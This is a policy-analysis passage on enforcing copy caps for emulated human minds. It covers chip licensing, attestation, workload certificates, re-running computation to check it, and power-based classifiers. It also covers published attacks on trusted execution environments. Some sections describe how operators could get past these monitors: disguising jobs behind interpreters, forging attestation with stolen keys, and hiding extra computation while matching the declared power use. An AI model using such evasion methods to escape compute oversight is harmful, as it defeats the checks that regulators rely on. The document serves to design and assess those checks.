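A large advantage of firmware licensing is that an update could add it to chips already in use. Petrie suggests making the update a legal duty, or a condition of the warranty and of permission to buy more chips. Each chip could then sign a statement that the new version was installed and the old one would no longer run. This would reach owners who want to stay on good terms with Nvidia and the regulator, but smuggled chips would stay on the old firmware.

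Hardware locks take longer to spread. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in FlexHEG would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI, from when the manufacturer starts work. They also suggest replacing the network card in existing servers with one that acts as the guarantee processor. This would be quicker, but the card would be easier to disconnect.

That estimate probably does not carry over to emulations. Old accelerators drop out of frontier AI because each new model needs far more computing power than the last, but an emulated human brain would not need more each year. If 625 H100s can hold a mind today, the same 625 could still hold it in ten years, provided they still work, and better software might let them hold several. Chips sold before the licensing rule would therefore remain a threat until they wore out or cost too much to power.

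Owners of licensed chips might tamper with the meter or its clock, or save up unused licences for a time when the regulator stops issuing them. Petrie proposes comparing several independent readings, cancelling the remaining allowance if they disagree, and asking for proof that old licences have run down before issuing new ones. Copying the regulator's signing key would be worse, as the leak of the HDCP master key showed for video. Requiring signatures from several regulators makes that harder, and giving each batch of chips its own key limits the damage.

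### When a licence runs out on a mind

Some of these defences are harmless when a chip is training a model but could harm an emulated person running on it. Cancelling an allowance because two clocks disagree would delay an AI company by about an hour, but it would halt an emulation, and she would lose everything she had experienced since her last backup.

A mind spread over many chips would be especially vulnerable, because a single expired licence could stop all of her. Suppose each chip has a 1 in 100,000 chance per day of failing to renew, through a lost message or a clerical error, and failures are independent. An emulation on 625 chips would stop about once every 160 days, and one on 10,000 chips about once every 10 days. If Petrie's embedded circuits reached zero at slightly different moments, calculations might also start to go wrong before the chip stopped, and the host would have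 to discard the emulation's last few moments or risk restarting her from a damaged state.

Longer licences reduce the risk of accidental expiry. Petrie suggests making them valid for days, so that engineers have time to restore a broken connection, and sending them by satellite or courier in an emergency. But a longer licence also gives a thief more time to use a stolen chip. A better remedy might be a small reserve allowance at expiry, just large enough to save the emulated mind's state. Writing out an H100's 80 gigabytes of fast memory at 1 gigabyte a second takes 80 seconds. Petrie's firmware design has no such reserve and blocks every computation once the meter reaches zero.

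A saved mind still needs a licensed computer to run. If somebody destroyed every copy of the signing keys, no chip that depended on them would ever run again. A regulator could have much the same effect by refusing to sign licences, so who holds the keys matters at least as much as the design of the licensing mechanism.

As a safeguard against that power, Petrie and colleagues propose a basic set of computations that chips would allow even without a licence, which they compare to a bill of rights. For AI, it might cover small clusters or particular approved models. For emulations, it might let anyone who already had a licence keep living at a modest speed. But they warn that such permissions would be hard to correct afterwards. The permissions would also complicate a cap on copies, because one that covers a particular mind file covers every copy of that file on every chip that accepts it.

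## How a chip proves which program it is running

A regulator might want to license chips only for particular programs, such as weather models and approved emulators. A meter can't enforce such a licence because it records how much a chip computes, not which program it runs. The usual tool is attestation, which cloud companies already sell. The hardware signs a statement about the software loaded on it. Attestation identifies code well but reveals much less about the data the code is processing, and researchers have repeatedly forged the signed statements on machines they could physically open.

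### From a key in the silicon to a signed report

Attestation relies on hash functions, which turn a file of any size into a short fingerprint, typically 256 bits long. Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different fingerprint, and for the functions in current use, nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same fingerprint.

Suppose an agency has approved an emulation program, here called Emulator 4, and a host wants to show that a machine is running it.

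1. During manufacture, the chip receives a secret signing key that its owner is not supposed to be able to read. The manufacturer vouches for the matching public key.
2. When the power comes on, a small program in permanent memory hashes the firmware before starting it. The firmware then hashes the operating system, which in turn hashes Emulator 4.
3. The agency sends a fresh random number, as in a registry check, and the chip signs a report containing that number and the hashes.
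4. The agency checks the signature and compares the hashes with its approved list.

The random number stops the host from replaying an old report. In step 2, the chip usually keeps one running value and updates it at each stage:

new value = hash(old value, hash of the next program)

Later software can add to this value but cannot reset it, so a malicious program that loads late cannot erase the record that it was loaded.

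Each program measures the next, so nothing checks the first. Baker and colleagues warn that malicious firmware might hide its own faults, and suggest taking a sample of chips apart to scan the memory that holds the first program. An agency that distrusts the manufacturer also needs its own list of correct hashes. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides could produce one together by simulating a proper start-up on hardware that protects each side's secrets.

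The report describes the machine only at launch, so the host could restart it with different software a minute later. Baker and colleagues list several remedies. The agency could send challenges at random times and demand fast replies, or the chip could contain a counter that goes up whenever it runs without approved firmware. They place more emphasis on secure boot, which prevents a chip from starting system software that lacks an approved signature. If the owner cannot switch secure boot off, the approved system software stays in control of whatever runs afterwards.

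### The approved emulator and the disguised one

The chip's report identifies the emulator but not the mind it is running. Emulator 4 has the same hash whether it is running the contract lawyer with her consent, her 501st copy under a cap of 500, or a mind stolen from a stranger.

Attestation is still useful because the agency can write its rules into the approved program and check that nobody has removed them. For example, if Emulator 4 refuses to open a mind file without a valid consent record, a passing report shows that the refusal was in force. A host who wants to break the rules will therefore avoid Emulator 4.

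The easiest way to avoid this check is to use an interpreter, a program that reads instructions from a file and carries them out. The software that runs Python programs is one example, and nearly every data centre has it. A host could write an emulator in Python and declare it as a study of protein folding. The chip's report would correctly identify the interpreter, which is on everybody's approved list, and the emulator would count as data. Software for running neural networks is almost as flexible, because it accepts a description of a network and a very large table of numbers, and a host could supply a brain's wiring in that form.

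The agency also cannot solve this by analysing every file that an interpreter might read, because Rice's theorem, a standard result in computability theory, rules out any general procedure for deciding what an arbitrary program does. The agency can avoid this limit by accepting only programs written in a form it can check, but then it has to reject a great deal of ordinary computing. A short approved list prevents many lawful customers from working, while a long one lets a determined host run an emulation under another name.

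Some researchers want attestation to cover what a program does after it starts. *WarpGuard* (2026) works towards this for programs that run on a processor and a GPU together, by attesting to control flow, the order in which a program's instructions run. This might expose a hijacked program, but it would be less useful for identifying a mind, because an emulator runs roughly the same sequence of instructions for every mind, applying the same equations to each neuron in turn.

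### Hashing a mind that keeps changing

One fix is to hash the mind file as well as the program. This is sensible for AI models because their weights, the numbers learned in training, normally stay fixed during use, so the same hash continues to identify the model. *PAL*M* (2026) proposes a way for hardware to attest to the properties of large generative models.

If the emulator updates an emulated person's neurons for every 0.1 milliseconds of brain time, she passes through 864 million states in a day at normal speed, and practically every one has a different hash. The hash of her mind file identifies only her starting state and no longer matches after the first update. Hashes are also unsuitable for recognising a person, because a host could change her hash completely by altering one of her 100 trillion synapses.

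A chain of hashes would suit a mind better than an approved list. Every minute, the machine could hash the mind's complete state and sign a certificate recording, for example, that Emulator 4 took the mind from state A to state B on these 625 chips between 12:00 and 12:01. The next certificate would have to begin at B. If two certificates begin at A, somebody has copied the mind. If the host alters a synapse before starting the second copy, that copy begins from a state at which no earlier certificate ends, and the agency can demand an explanation. It would accept only a new brain scan or a registered backup.

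Nobody has built such a chain for a brain simulation. It would have to cover every chip at the same simulated instant. It would also record a person's whereabouts minute by minute, so the agency would need a way to check it while keeping her life private. The chain would work only if the host could not hide certificates.

### Certificates the host cannot throw away

Baker and colleagues describe workload certificates, which are signed records of this kind for AI. The operator declares what each job is and which parts of memory hold the model and the data. The system software compares the declaration with the code and the activity it can observe, then signs a certificate of what ran. Developers have released a limited version as open-source software.

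A dishonest host could show the certificates for 500 copies and delete the one for the 501st. Baker and colleagues suggest that each chip keep a count of the certificates it has signed, in memory that the owner cannot alter. The inspector asks for the count, again with a fresh random number, and if a certificate is missing, the count will exceed the number of certificates shown. Compute accounting gives a second check, because a deleted certificate leaves chip-hours unexplained. Unapproved chips mixed in with approved ones could do unrecorded work, so the approved chips would need to check one another's credentials before exchanging data.

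All this works fairly well against a host who uses Emulator 4 and lies about the number of copies. For the emulator disguised as protein folding, the certificate would record a false description unless the system software could detect the disguise, which Baker and colleagues list as an open problem. As partial tests, they suggest that inspectors could ask where the data came from, check whether its statistics fit the declared purpose, and require the code to have the structure normal for such work. A weather model's input, for example, should contain temperatures and wind speeds that roughly match public records. A host would have to work quite hard to make 50 terabytes of synapse data pass that test, though encoding tricks might do it.

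### Re-running a minute of a life

Re-running a program can also test its certificate, just as it confirms declared jobs in compute accounting. For a physics simulation, Baker and colleagues propose saving the state at intervals, picking random pairs of neighbouring saves, and re-running the program from the first save in each pair to check that it reaches the second. An emulation is a physics simulation, so the method should also work in principle, though each re-run briefly adds another running copy of the emulated mind.

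Storage is the first practical difficulty. At 50 terabytes per state, the smallest size in the 2008 estimates, saving one state a minute would take 72,000 terabytes a day for each mind. The host could instead keep only the latest minute. It would send the agency hashes of the minute's first and last states, and the agency would then say whether to preserve that minute. The host could not tailor its hashes to the agency's choices, because it would send them before learning which minutes the agency wanted. If the agency chose ten minutes a day for each mind, a trusted cluster big enough to run one mind at normal speed could check 144 minds.

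Only ten of each day's 1,440 minutes are checked. As with a registry, a month's 300 checks would probably expose a host who falsified one minute in a hundred, but a single false minute has only a 0.7% chance of being checked. One false minute can change whom the record is about. Suppose the host records the lawyer until noon, falsely records an ordinary minute, and from 12:01 records somebody else. Every later certificate is accurate, but the second person now occupies the lawyer's licensed place. Baker and colleagues call the equivalent in AI training "gluing". They recommend testing every segment with methods that need little computation, since random sampling will probably miss the join. For a mind, such a test might compare a few million synapses at the start and end of each minute, because a person's synapses change little in that time.

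An honest host could also fail the check. Computers round off their sums, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. In a network of neurons, that change may shift a spike and then everything after it. To prevent this, the emulator would have to fix the order of its arithmetic and record any random numbers it used. Baker and colleagues think this adds little overhead when running AI models, but nobody knows how much it would add for a brain spread over hundreds of chips. The host would also have to record everything the emulation saw and heard during the minute, including what her clients told her in confidence.

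A host could still cheat even when the re-run matches exactly. Baker and colleagues distinguish faithfulness, which means that the declared program produces the declared result, from uniqueness, which means that the host had no practical way to get the result without running the program as declared. For example, a host could submit code that copies a prepared answer out of its "input data", and the re-run would match perfectly. Baker and colleagues offer various tests against such tricks, but these are rules of thumb, and somebody may find a way to evade them.

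### What current accelerators can attest to

These reports come from a processor's trusted execution environment, the kind of protected area that 4K disc players relied on. Running programs inside one is called confidential computing, which began on ordinary processors. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains that Nvidia extended it to accelerators with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

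*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this works on newer machines. Intel's processor signs a report on the software, and the GPU signs a separate report on itself. The GPU releases the session keys only after every signature in the chain has been verified. The hardware encrypts data in the processor's memory and on the links between chips, so the company that owns the building should be unable to read it. A regulator, or the emulation herself, could protect a mind file with the same check, by keeping the file encrypted and giving the key only to a machine whose report passes.

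The coverage has gaps that would matter for a large mind. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports that Nvidia's B300 system offers protected groups of one, two, four or eight GPUs. Eight of these GPUs have about 2.3 terabytes of fast memory in total, so a 50-terabyte mind would need at least 22 such groups. The paper leaves the network between servers to future work. Even within a group, customers cannot yet get attestation of the program that manages the links between GPUs, or of the tables that route data across them. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security review of the same technology, calls it proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect.

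Confidential computing can also undermine a copy cap, because it is designed to hide a customer's work from the data centre. A customer who rents protected machines to run an illegal emulation gets the same privacy as a hospital processing patient records, and an honest data centre could not see what was running. By default, the attestation report goes to whoever rents the machine, so the rules would have to require customers to share their reports with the agency.

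A genuine report also does not guarantee that data will go to the machine it describes. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) covers research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which found that an attacker could divert a connection meant to end inside an attested machine to a different one after the client had verified the right machine. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this. An emulation who moved between data centres over such a connection might be diverted to a kidnapper's machine despite checking the reports carefully.

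### When the owner is the adversary

Several research teams have shown since 2025 that a person with physical access to a server can defeat its attestation cheaply. The first result, WireTap, appeared in September 2025 and affected an older Intel technology. According to a forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the researchers used equipment costing under $1,000 to obtain a signing key and forge reports that Intel's own checking software accepted. They used a forged report to join the test network of a live service as a trusted member, and recommended that such networks stop admitting arbitrary machines based on attestation alone.

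A month later, an attack named TEE.fail extended the problem to current Intel and AMD server processors at similar cost. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, wrote that it defeats the latest protections from Intel, AMD and Nvidia. The team did not have to break into the GPU, because Nvidia's attestation relies on the server's main processor. Whoever controls the processor's keys can undermine the GPU's report too, as the researchers explained in a passage quoted by SecurityWeek.

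In September 2026 a team from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google published DDRop, an attack that needs a device costing under $200. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the team gained full control of protected programs on Intel machines and could forge attestation, but the effect on AMD machines was more limited. A simple software patch will not stop the attack.

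The makers mostly replied that they had never promised to stop such physical attacks. Intel repeated in its *TEE.fail* (2025) announcement that they are out of scope. It did not plan to list the earlier findings as official vulnerabilities, though it pointed customers to a stronger memory protection mode that can help. SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD intended to issue fixes for TEE.fail. Both companies said DDRop was out of scope too. The makers respond differently to flaws that attackers can exploit remotely. In April 2026, ETH Zurich disclosed that a malicious cloud host could forge AMD's reports using software alone, and AMD issued firmware updates, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*.

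The makers' position is reasonable for their market. A hospital that rents servers from a large cloud company mainly worries about hackers and nosy staff, and the cloud company guards its buildings and has a reputation to lose. Under a copy cap, the owner of the chips has the motive to cheat. He has the machines in his possession, so he can take as long as he likes, and he can buy spares to practise on. The $1,000 of equipment adds little to the roughly $20 million that 625 H100s would cost. Once he has a key, his forged reports look exactly like real ones, and the manufacturer cannot revoke the key until it learns of the theft.

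Attestation is therefore most useful against people who don't have physical access to the machine, such as a tenant in somebody else's data centre. Against a commercial host, it may be enough when combined with seals, cameras and surprise visits, because to cheat, the host would have to open a server without leaving traces. I don't expect it to work against a government that runs its own sites.

Better hardware is coming slowly. In November 2026 AMD announced chips with a second layer of silicon that detects physical attacks and stops the chip from starting. These chips are for defence, finance and networking equipment, not data-centre accelerators, and samples are due only in the second half of 2027. According to TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, AMD itself says that tamper-resistant does not mean tamper-proof. Replacing chips that are already installed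 would also be expensive, as Baker and colleagues put the price of swapping 4 million H100s at $120 billion.

### Six layers, five of which don't trust the chip

Baker and colleagues expect chip security to keep failing for some time, so they arrange their methods for verifying AI agreements in six largely independent layers. Each layer, if fully developed, should detect violations on its own. Only one relies on security features built into the host's accelerators. The last column of the table applies the scheme to emulations, which they did not consider.

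| Layer | Trusts the host's chips? | Weak point at an emulation site |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Yes | The owner may extract the keys |
| Taps on the network between chips | No | A mind that fits in one server sends little over the network |
| Power meters and other sensors, with re-running on trusted computers | No | Imprecise, and inspectors have to run part of a mind |
| Whistleblower programmes | No | The staff may be copies of one loyal person |
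| Interviews with staff | No | The host can restore an emulated employee from a backup made before she saw anything |
| National intelligence | No | Weaker states depend on what stronger ones find |

The taps and sensors are separate devices, which both sides can examine before they are installed. They can be much simpler than an accelerator, and designers can make them secure without slowing the accelerator down. They still need protection from tampering, and the designs are unfinished. A tap that recorded everything would fill a one-terabyte drive in 0.1 to 10 seconds, so it would have to record only a sample. It also has to be able to read the traffic. If the host uses confidential computing, the links carry encrypted data, and the host must either share the keys with the inspectors' equipment or turn the encryption off. Sensors don't need to read the traffic, but inspectors then have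 to guess the program from its outward signs.

The three layers based on people need the least new technology. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, any of whom might report a violation. They worry that automation will shrink that number. Emulations would make the problem worse, since one trusted engineer could be copied into every post on the site, and her copies would probably all make the same choice about whether to report. The illegal copies could also be witnesses, but a copy who has never been told how many others exist may not know she has anything to report.

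## Telling an emulation from other computing

A host who has extracted a chip's signing key can forge its reports, so inspectors may have to classify a program by its power use, data movement and running time, which they can measure for any program without reading its code. Researchers have tested this method, called workload classification, on AI, with good results on ordinary programs and mixed results on disguised ones. Nobody has tested it on a human emulation, because none exists.

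### What inspectors can measure from outside

Cloud companies already collect much of the necessary data. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) sorts it by how hard it is to falsify. Billing records show how many accelerators a customer rented, of what type and for how long, and the customer can hardly alter them. Companies also track power use and the traffic between machines to keep their equipment working, and some record how busy each accelerator's processor and memory are. Customers can disguise these patterns by changing their programs, though this would probably slow the programs down. The companies don't normally look at customers' code or data.

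Heim and colleagues expected the largest AI training runs of 2024 to stand out because they would use tens of thousands of accelerators at a fairly constant rate, with regular patterns of traffic between chips and little traffic to the outside. An earlier classifier, fitted to a public dataset of more than 3,000 jobs, had reached 95% accuracy across ten kinds of AI model. But researchers had run most of the jobs in such studies themselves, on few types of machine, so Heim and colleagues doubted that the results would carry over to a commercial data centre. They warned that even a 5% error rate might be too high if a mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

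### Experiments on AI training

Most of the work since then has tried to tell training from inference. Inference runs data forward through a model. Training also works backward through the model to find how each weight contributed to the error, then updates the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training needs roughly three times as much energy as inference for the same amount of text.

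Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, took nine built-in readings once a second, including power, temperature and memory use, from nine types of Nvidia GPU. Their classifier identified training with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3% of other work. They then spent five rounds inventing ways to disguise training and refitting the classifier to catch them. It always caught disguises it had examples of, but new ones were harder to catch. In the last round, the disguised training ran only while a copy of the classifier put the chance of training below 30%. Disguises like this escaped detection up to 94% of the time. After refitting, the classifier caught 43% to 87% of the disguises of this type that it had no examples of.

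Training that ran on several GPUs at once was much harder to hide, and the classifier caught at least 99.6% of it, partly because of the traffic between the chips. This is mildly encouraging for detecting an emulated mind spread over hundreds of chips. However, the operator controls the software that produces the readings, so a dishonest one could replace them with a recording of lawful work.

An external sensor avoids that problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 accelerator and made five-second recordings at ten million samples a second. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for language models it had no examples of. The clearest sign of training was a brief, deep dip in power as the program updated the weights.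 They also tested four ways to disguise training, which cut training speed by 28% to 69%. The most effective disguise updated only a small set of added weights, between long stretches of inference. The classifier detected it 48% to 88% of the time, or at least 98% once they added a rule that looks for the dip.

A meter on the whole building would be easier to install. In a large training run, all the chips calculate at the same time and then exchange results, repeating this cycle about once a second. Power drops by around 30% during each exchange. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates a meter that detects this rhythm. With at least two readings a second, the meter detected 96% or more of undisguised runs at a 1% false-alarm rate. The most effective disguise varied the amount of work in each cycle, but the meter detected 87% of those runs within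 a day. Small-scale tests suggested that this disguise nearly doubles the computing needed to train a model. These results come from simulated power data, and other programs with a similar rhythm would also trigger the alarm.

Power draw is a poor guide to how much computation a machine has done. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the values being multiplied, where the data sits in memory and the chip's voltage, and the operator controls all of these. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found that an operator could match the energy use of the declared work while hiding extra operations equal to at least 41% of the machine's declared capacity. If inspectors can re-run the declared work under known conditions, the most an operator could hide falls to 5.9% in the strictest case. At a site with 100,000 accelerators, that is the output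 of 5,900 chips, enough to hold nine emulations of the least demanding kind.

### Nvidia's mining limiter

Nvidia has already sold chips with a built-in classifier. In early 2021, cryptocurrency miners were buying up graphics cards meant for gamers. On 18 February, Wuebbling (2021) announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* that the new RTX 3060, which went on sale a week later, would detect the mining of one currency, Ethereum, and run it at half speed. According to TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060*, an Nvidia spokesman said that a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and its firmware prevented anyone from removing the limit.

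The mining limit lasted less than three weeks. In mid-March Nvidia released a test driver, version 470.05, that lacked part of the limiting code, and AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* reported that cards using it could mine at full speed. Nvidia restored the limit in a later driver and extended it to other models, but only on newly made cards.

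Ethereum mining was about as easy a target as a classifier could have, because every miner had to run the same published algorithm. But the limiter covered only that algorithm. Tyson (2021), in *Nvidia GeForce 470.05 driver kills RTX 3060 hash rate limiter*, notes that some early reports of a hack turned out to involve miners collecting a different currency, Ravencoin. Emulation has no fixed algorithm, since two programs could run the same person with different equations, time steps and arrangements of her neurons across the chips.

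### What an emulation might look like

The signs in this table are conjecture. They follow from how today's brain simulations work and from what an emulated person would need.

| Possible sign | Other programs that share it | How a host could blur it |
|---|---|---|
| A rapid, steady cycle of updates | Neuroscience and physics simulations, game servers | Add irregular pauses, or update neurons only when a spike arrives |
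| A very large memory that the program keeps and constantly rewrites | Databases, AI agents with long memory | Move part of the mind to slower storage |
| Many small messages along fixed routes between chips | Neuroscience simulations, analysis of social networks | Bundle the messages or add dummy traffic |
| Modest, regular input and output | Video calls, AI agents, remote-controlled robots | Add unrelated traffic |
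| A job that runs for years | Websites, databases, AI services | Move the mind between sites under new job names |

The update cycle is the easiest of these to calculate. An update every 0.1 milliseconds of brain time means 10,000 updates a second at speed 1. A building's meter that takes a few readings a second would miss the cycle, but a fast probe on a chip's power cable might pick it up. The cycle would speed up with the mind, to 100,000 updates a second at speed 10, so a clear reading could show how fast the mind was running.

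Unfortunately, a host could probably hide this cycle much more easily than an AI company can hide training. Varying the work in each training cycle makes a model learn less from the same computation. An emulation reaches the same next state however long the host waits before calculating it, and she wouldn't notice the wait. Her clients might notice a delay of a tenth of a second, but 1,000 updates fit in that time, and the host could vary their timing freely within it if the chips had spare capacity.

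Memory may be a better sign. A program that answers questions with an AI model normally discards its temporary data after each conversation, whereas an emulated person needs her changing synapses for the rest of her life. An AI agent with long-term memory is more like an emulation, especially if it stores what it learns by changing its own weights. But many current agents store their memories as text, which takes far less than 50 terabytes.

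Neuroscience simulations are the hardest programs to tell apart from an emulation, because they may run the same software. One lab might fill in the synapses at random from average data, while another loads the synapses measured in a contract lawyer's brain. The two simulations could have nearly identical power use, memory traffic and messages.

There are also no examples of emulations to train a classifier on, and classifiers can behave unpredictably on kinds of programs they weren't trained on. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) took two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp and tested them on prefill, a kind of inference in which a model reads a prompt. One labelled all of the prefill as training. The other labelled only 2.4% of it as training, but missed a training run hidden alongside inference. An inspector could not have predicted from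 the classifiers themselves which mistake each would make.

### Mostly false alarms

Even an accurate classifier would produce mostly false alarms if undeclared emulations were rare. Suppose data centres run 1,000,000 jobs, of which 100 are undeclared emulations. A classifier catches 95% of the emulations and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. Inspectors receive 95 real alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. If each alarm takes one inspector a day to investigate, checking all 10,094 would take 46 inspectors about a year.

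In general, if *p* is the share of jobs that are undeclared emulations, *s* the share of those that the classifier catches, and *f* the share of other jobs that it wrongly flags, then:

share of alarms that are real = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Published test results can make this problem easy to miss. About 97% of the training alarms in Rahman and Tajdari's tests were correct, but 867 of their 1,404 runs were training. The table shows how an emulation classifier with the same error rates would perform, along with two ways to reduce false alarms.

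| Method | Real alarms | False alarms | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test: catches 95%, wrongly flags 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| One test with Rahman and Tajdari's error rates | 99 | 30,597 | 0.3% |
| Two independent tests, each as in the first row | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| First test, applied only to the 2,000 largest jobs | 95 | 19 | 83% |

A second test helps less if its errors are related to those of the first. A neuroscience simulation that resembles an emulation in its power use will probably resemble one in its memory traffic too. Watching the same job for longer averages out random errors, but it doesn't make a similar program easier to tell from an emulation.

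Filtering jobs by size works better, and inspectors could do this from billing records. The last row assumes that only 2,000 of the million jobs use enough chips to hold a mind, and that all 100 emulations are among them. This is plausible if a mind needs 625 chips. If a mind fits on 18, far more ordinary jobs would pass the filter and false alarms would increase again.

### Why no test can recognise every emulator

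Inspectors with access to the code could try to analyse it instead, but no tool can correctly determine for every program whether it will ever run an emulation.

No tool can determine, for every program, whether it will ever run an emulated mind. For example, a program could check the even numbers from 4 upwards and start an emulation if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, unproven since 1742, is that no such number exists, so the tool would have to settle the conjecture to classify this program correctly. The program could use any other search instead, so the tool would need a general way to determine whether a search ever ends. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all programs. Rice's theorem extends his result to questions about a program's outputs. An emulation also differs from an imitation in its inner workings, which Rice's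 theorem does not cover, but the argument from the search still applies.

Inspectors can still recognise a familiar emulator that nobody has disguised. They can also run a program for an hour to see what it does in that time. But a cautious host could defeat this test with a program that forecasts the weather until it receives a secret password, and only then runs the emulation.

### Requiring declared programs

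A regime could instead require operators to declare what they run and to use only programs that can be checked. Such a program might have fixed limits on its memory and running time, a documented format for its data, and no ability to carry out arbitrary instructions from a file. Linux already applies a similar rule to small programs that users load into its core. It rejects any program that its checker cannot show to be safe and certain to finish, so it also rejects some harmless ones.

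Inspectors could then compare a chip's power use with recordings of the declared work. Scher and Thiergart doubted that power readings alone would be enough against a determined state, but thought that temporary access to the code would help, because inspectors could make correctly labelled recordings. Kimpson tested this on one H200. He fitted a model to the current the chip drew when idle and during the two phases of inference, reading a prompt and writing an answer. The model flagged readings that differed from these patterns, so it needed no examples of forbidden work, which is a large advantage because nobody has recorded an emulation. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

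An alarm in this system means only that the chip did something undeclared. In Kimpson's test, ordinary non-AI programs that were not on the list kept the alarm on almost continuously. Such an alarm could be enough to enforce a copy cap, because the law could make undeclared work itself a violation, so inspectors would not have to prove that the program was a mind.

The recordings are the weak point. If they leave out a lawful job, the alarm usually sounds whenever that job runs, so inspectors can tell something is wrong. But if an operator runs forbidden work while the inspectors are recording, the monitor can later miss such work without warning. When Kimpson added 18 stretches of training to the 340 short stretches of declared work used to set his alarm threshold, the monitor completely missed one hidden training run and raised no extra alarms on lawful work. Baker and colleagues would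 make the recordings on the inspectors' own hardware. This would keep the operator from tampering with them, but it works only if different chips give similar enough signals.

Inspectors would also have to test the monitor regularly with forbidden workloads that closely resemble the ones they fear. A large brain simulation would be the best available substitute for an emulation.

Declaring everything would heavily burden ordinary computing. Kimpson's experiment covered one small AI model on one chip, and in a side test that used recordings from a single session, 29% of the same kind of work on other days was wrongly flagged. A cloud company with thousands of customers would need recordings of many programs, made over several days, and researchers who rewrite their code daily would struggle to wait for an inspector each time. The rule would be tolerable only if it applied to jobs large enough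 to hold a mind, so it too depends on minds continuing to need large jobs.

Comparing a computer's power use with recordings of its declared program would not stop a neuroscience lab with a licence for brain simulations from loading data on a real person's synapses into that program. The power use would still match the recordings, so inspectors would have to check the data.

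## Counting copies without reading the minds

Checking the data in a brain simulation could mean reading somebody's mind. An inspector who reads the contract lawyer's file might find her memories, her passwords and whatever her clients have told her, and could take a copy of the file. The inspector only needs to know that no more than, say, three copies of her are running, ideally without learning whose copies they are.

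Cryptographers have solved similar problems for car sensors, online games and rented storage. Nobody has tried these methods on an emulation, so whether they would work for minds is conjecture, even where the mathematics is proven.

### At least three, but not at most three

Cryptography can show that a company holds at least a certain number of copies of a file. *Dynamic proofs of retrievability with low server storage* (2020) gives the example of a customer who pays for three copies in separate places to guard against data loss. A dishonest company could keep one copy and use it to answer every question about the other two. A proof of replication prevents this. *FileInsurer* (2022) explains that in the storage network Filecoin, the company uses a key to turn the file into a replica. With a different key for each copy, the three replicas differ. The encoding is deliberately slow, and an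 auditor who asks about a replica allows very little time for the answer. The company cannot rebuild a replica or fetch it from another server in that time, so it must be storing all three.

No such proof can show that the company holds at most three copies, because a fourth on a disk elsewhere changes none of its answers. Running copies are no different. Whatever a host proves about its own machines, another copy could be running on a machine that nobody has mentioned. An upper limit therefore has two parts:

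running copies ≤ copies on listed hardware + copies that unlisted hardware could run

Baker and colleagues divide the checking of AI agreements into two tasks. Inspectors must account for all the work at known data centres, and must separately establish that nobody has hidden ones. Enforcing a limit on copies involves the same two tasks. Private counting helps only with the first, so somebody still has to search for hidden data centres.

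A proof of storage might even put an upper limit on the number of copies on listed hardware. Suppose a site has 3,000 H100s, with 240 terabytes of fast memory between them, and a licence for three minds of 50 terabytes each. Inspectors could require the site to keep 45 terabytes of random data in that memory and query the data at random moments, demanding answers faster than a disk could supply them. That would leave 45 terabytes beside the three minds, too little for a fourth, and the inspectors would learn nothing about the minds. This is only a sketch, and it fails if copies can share data. If copies of one mind could share half of their data, six would fit in the 195 terabytes not holding random data.

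### Three tokens an hour

*How to Win the Clone Wars* (Camenisch, Hohenberger and colleagues, 2006) describes a more practical method. In one of its examples, players of an online game must prove that they hold a licence without revealing who they are. The difficulty is stopping a million people from playing on one licence. The paper's solution gives each licence holder a dispenser of *n* electronic tokens, which refills at the start of every period. A copy cap could work in much the same way, with running copies in place of players.

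Suppose the cap is three copies per mind and each period lasts an hour. Every running copy has to spend one token an hour to get computing power.

1. The lawyer identifies herself to an agency and receives a dispenser. It holds her secret key, a secret random number *s* called the seed, and the agency's signature on both. The agency signs without seeing either number, so it knows that she has registered but cannot recognise her tokens later.
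2. When one of her copies wants to run, the chip sends it a fresh random number *R*.
3. The copy replies with the token's serial number, a tag that depends on *R*, and a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Here the statement is that the agency signed the secrets behind this token, that it is one of the three for this hour, and that the copy calculated the serial number and tag correctly.
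4. The chip checks the proof and adds the serial number and tag to a database that all chips share.

The serial number is:

S = g^(1/(s + 8t + J))

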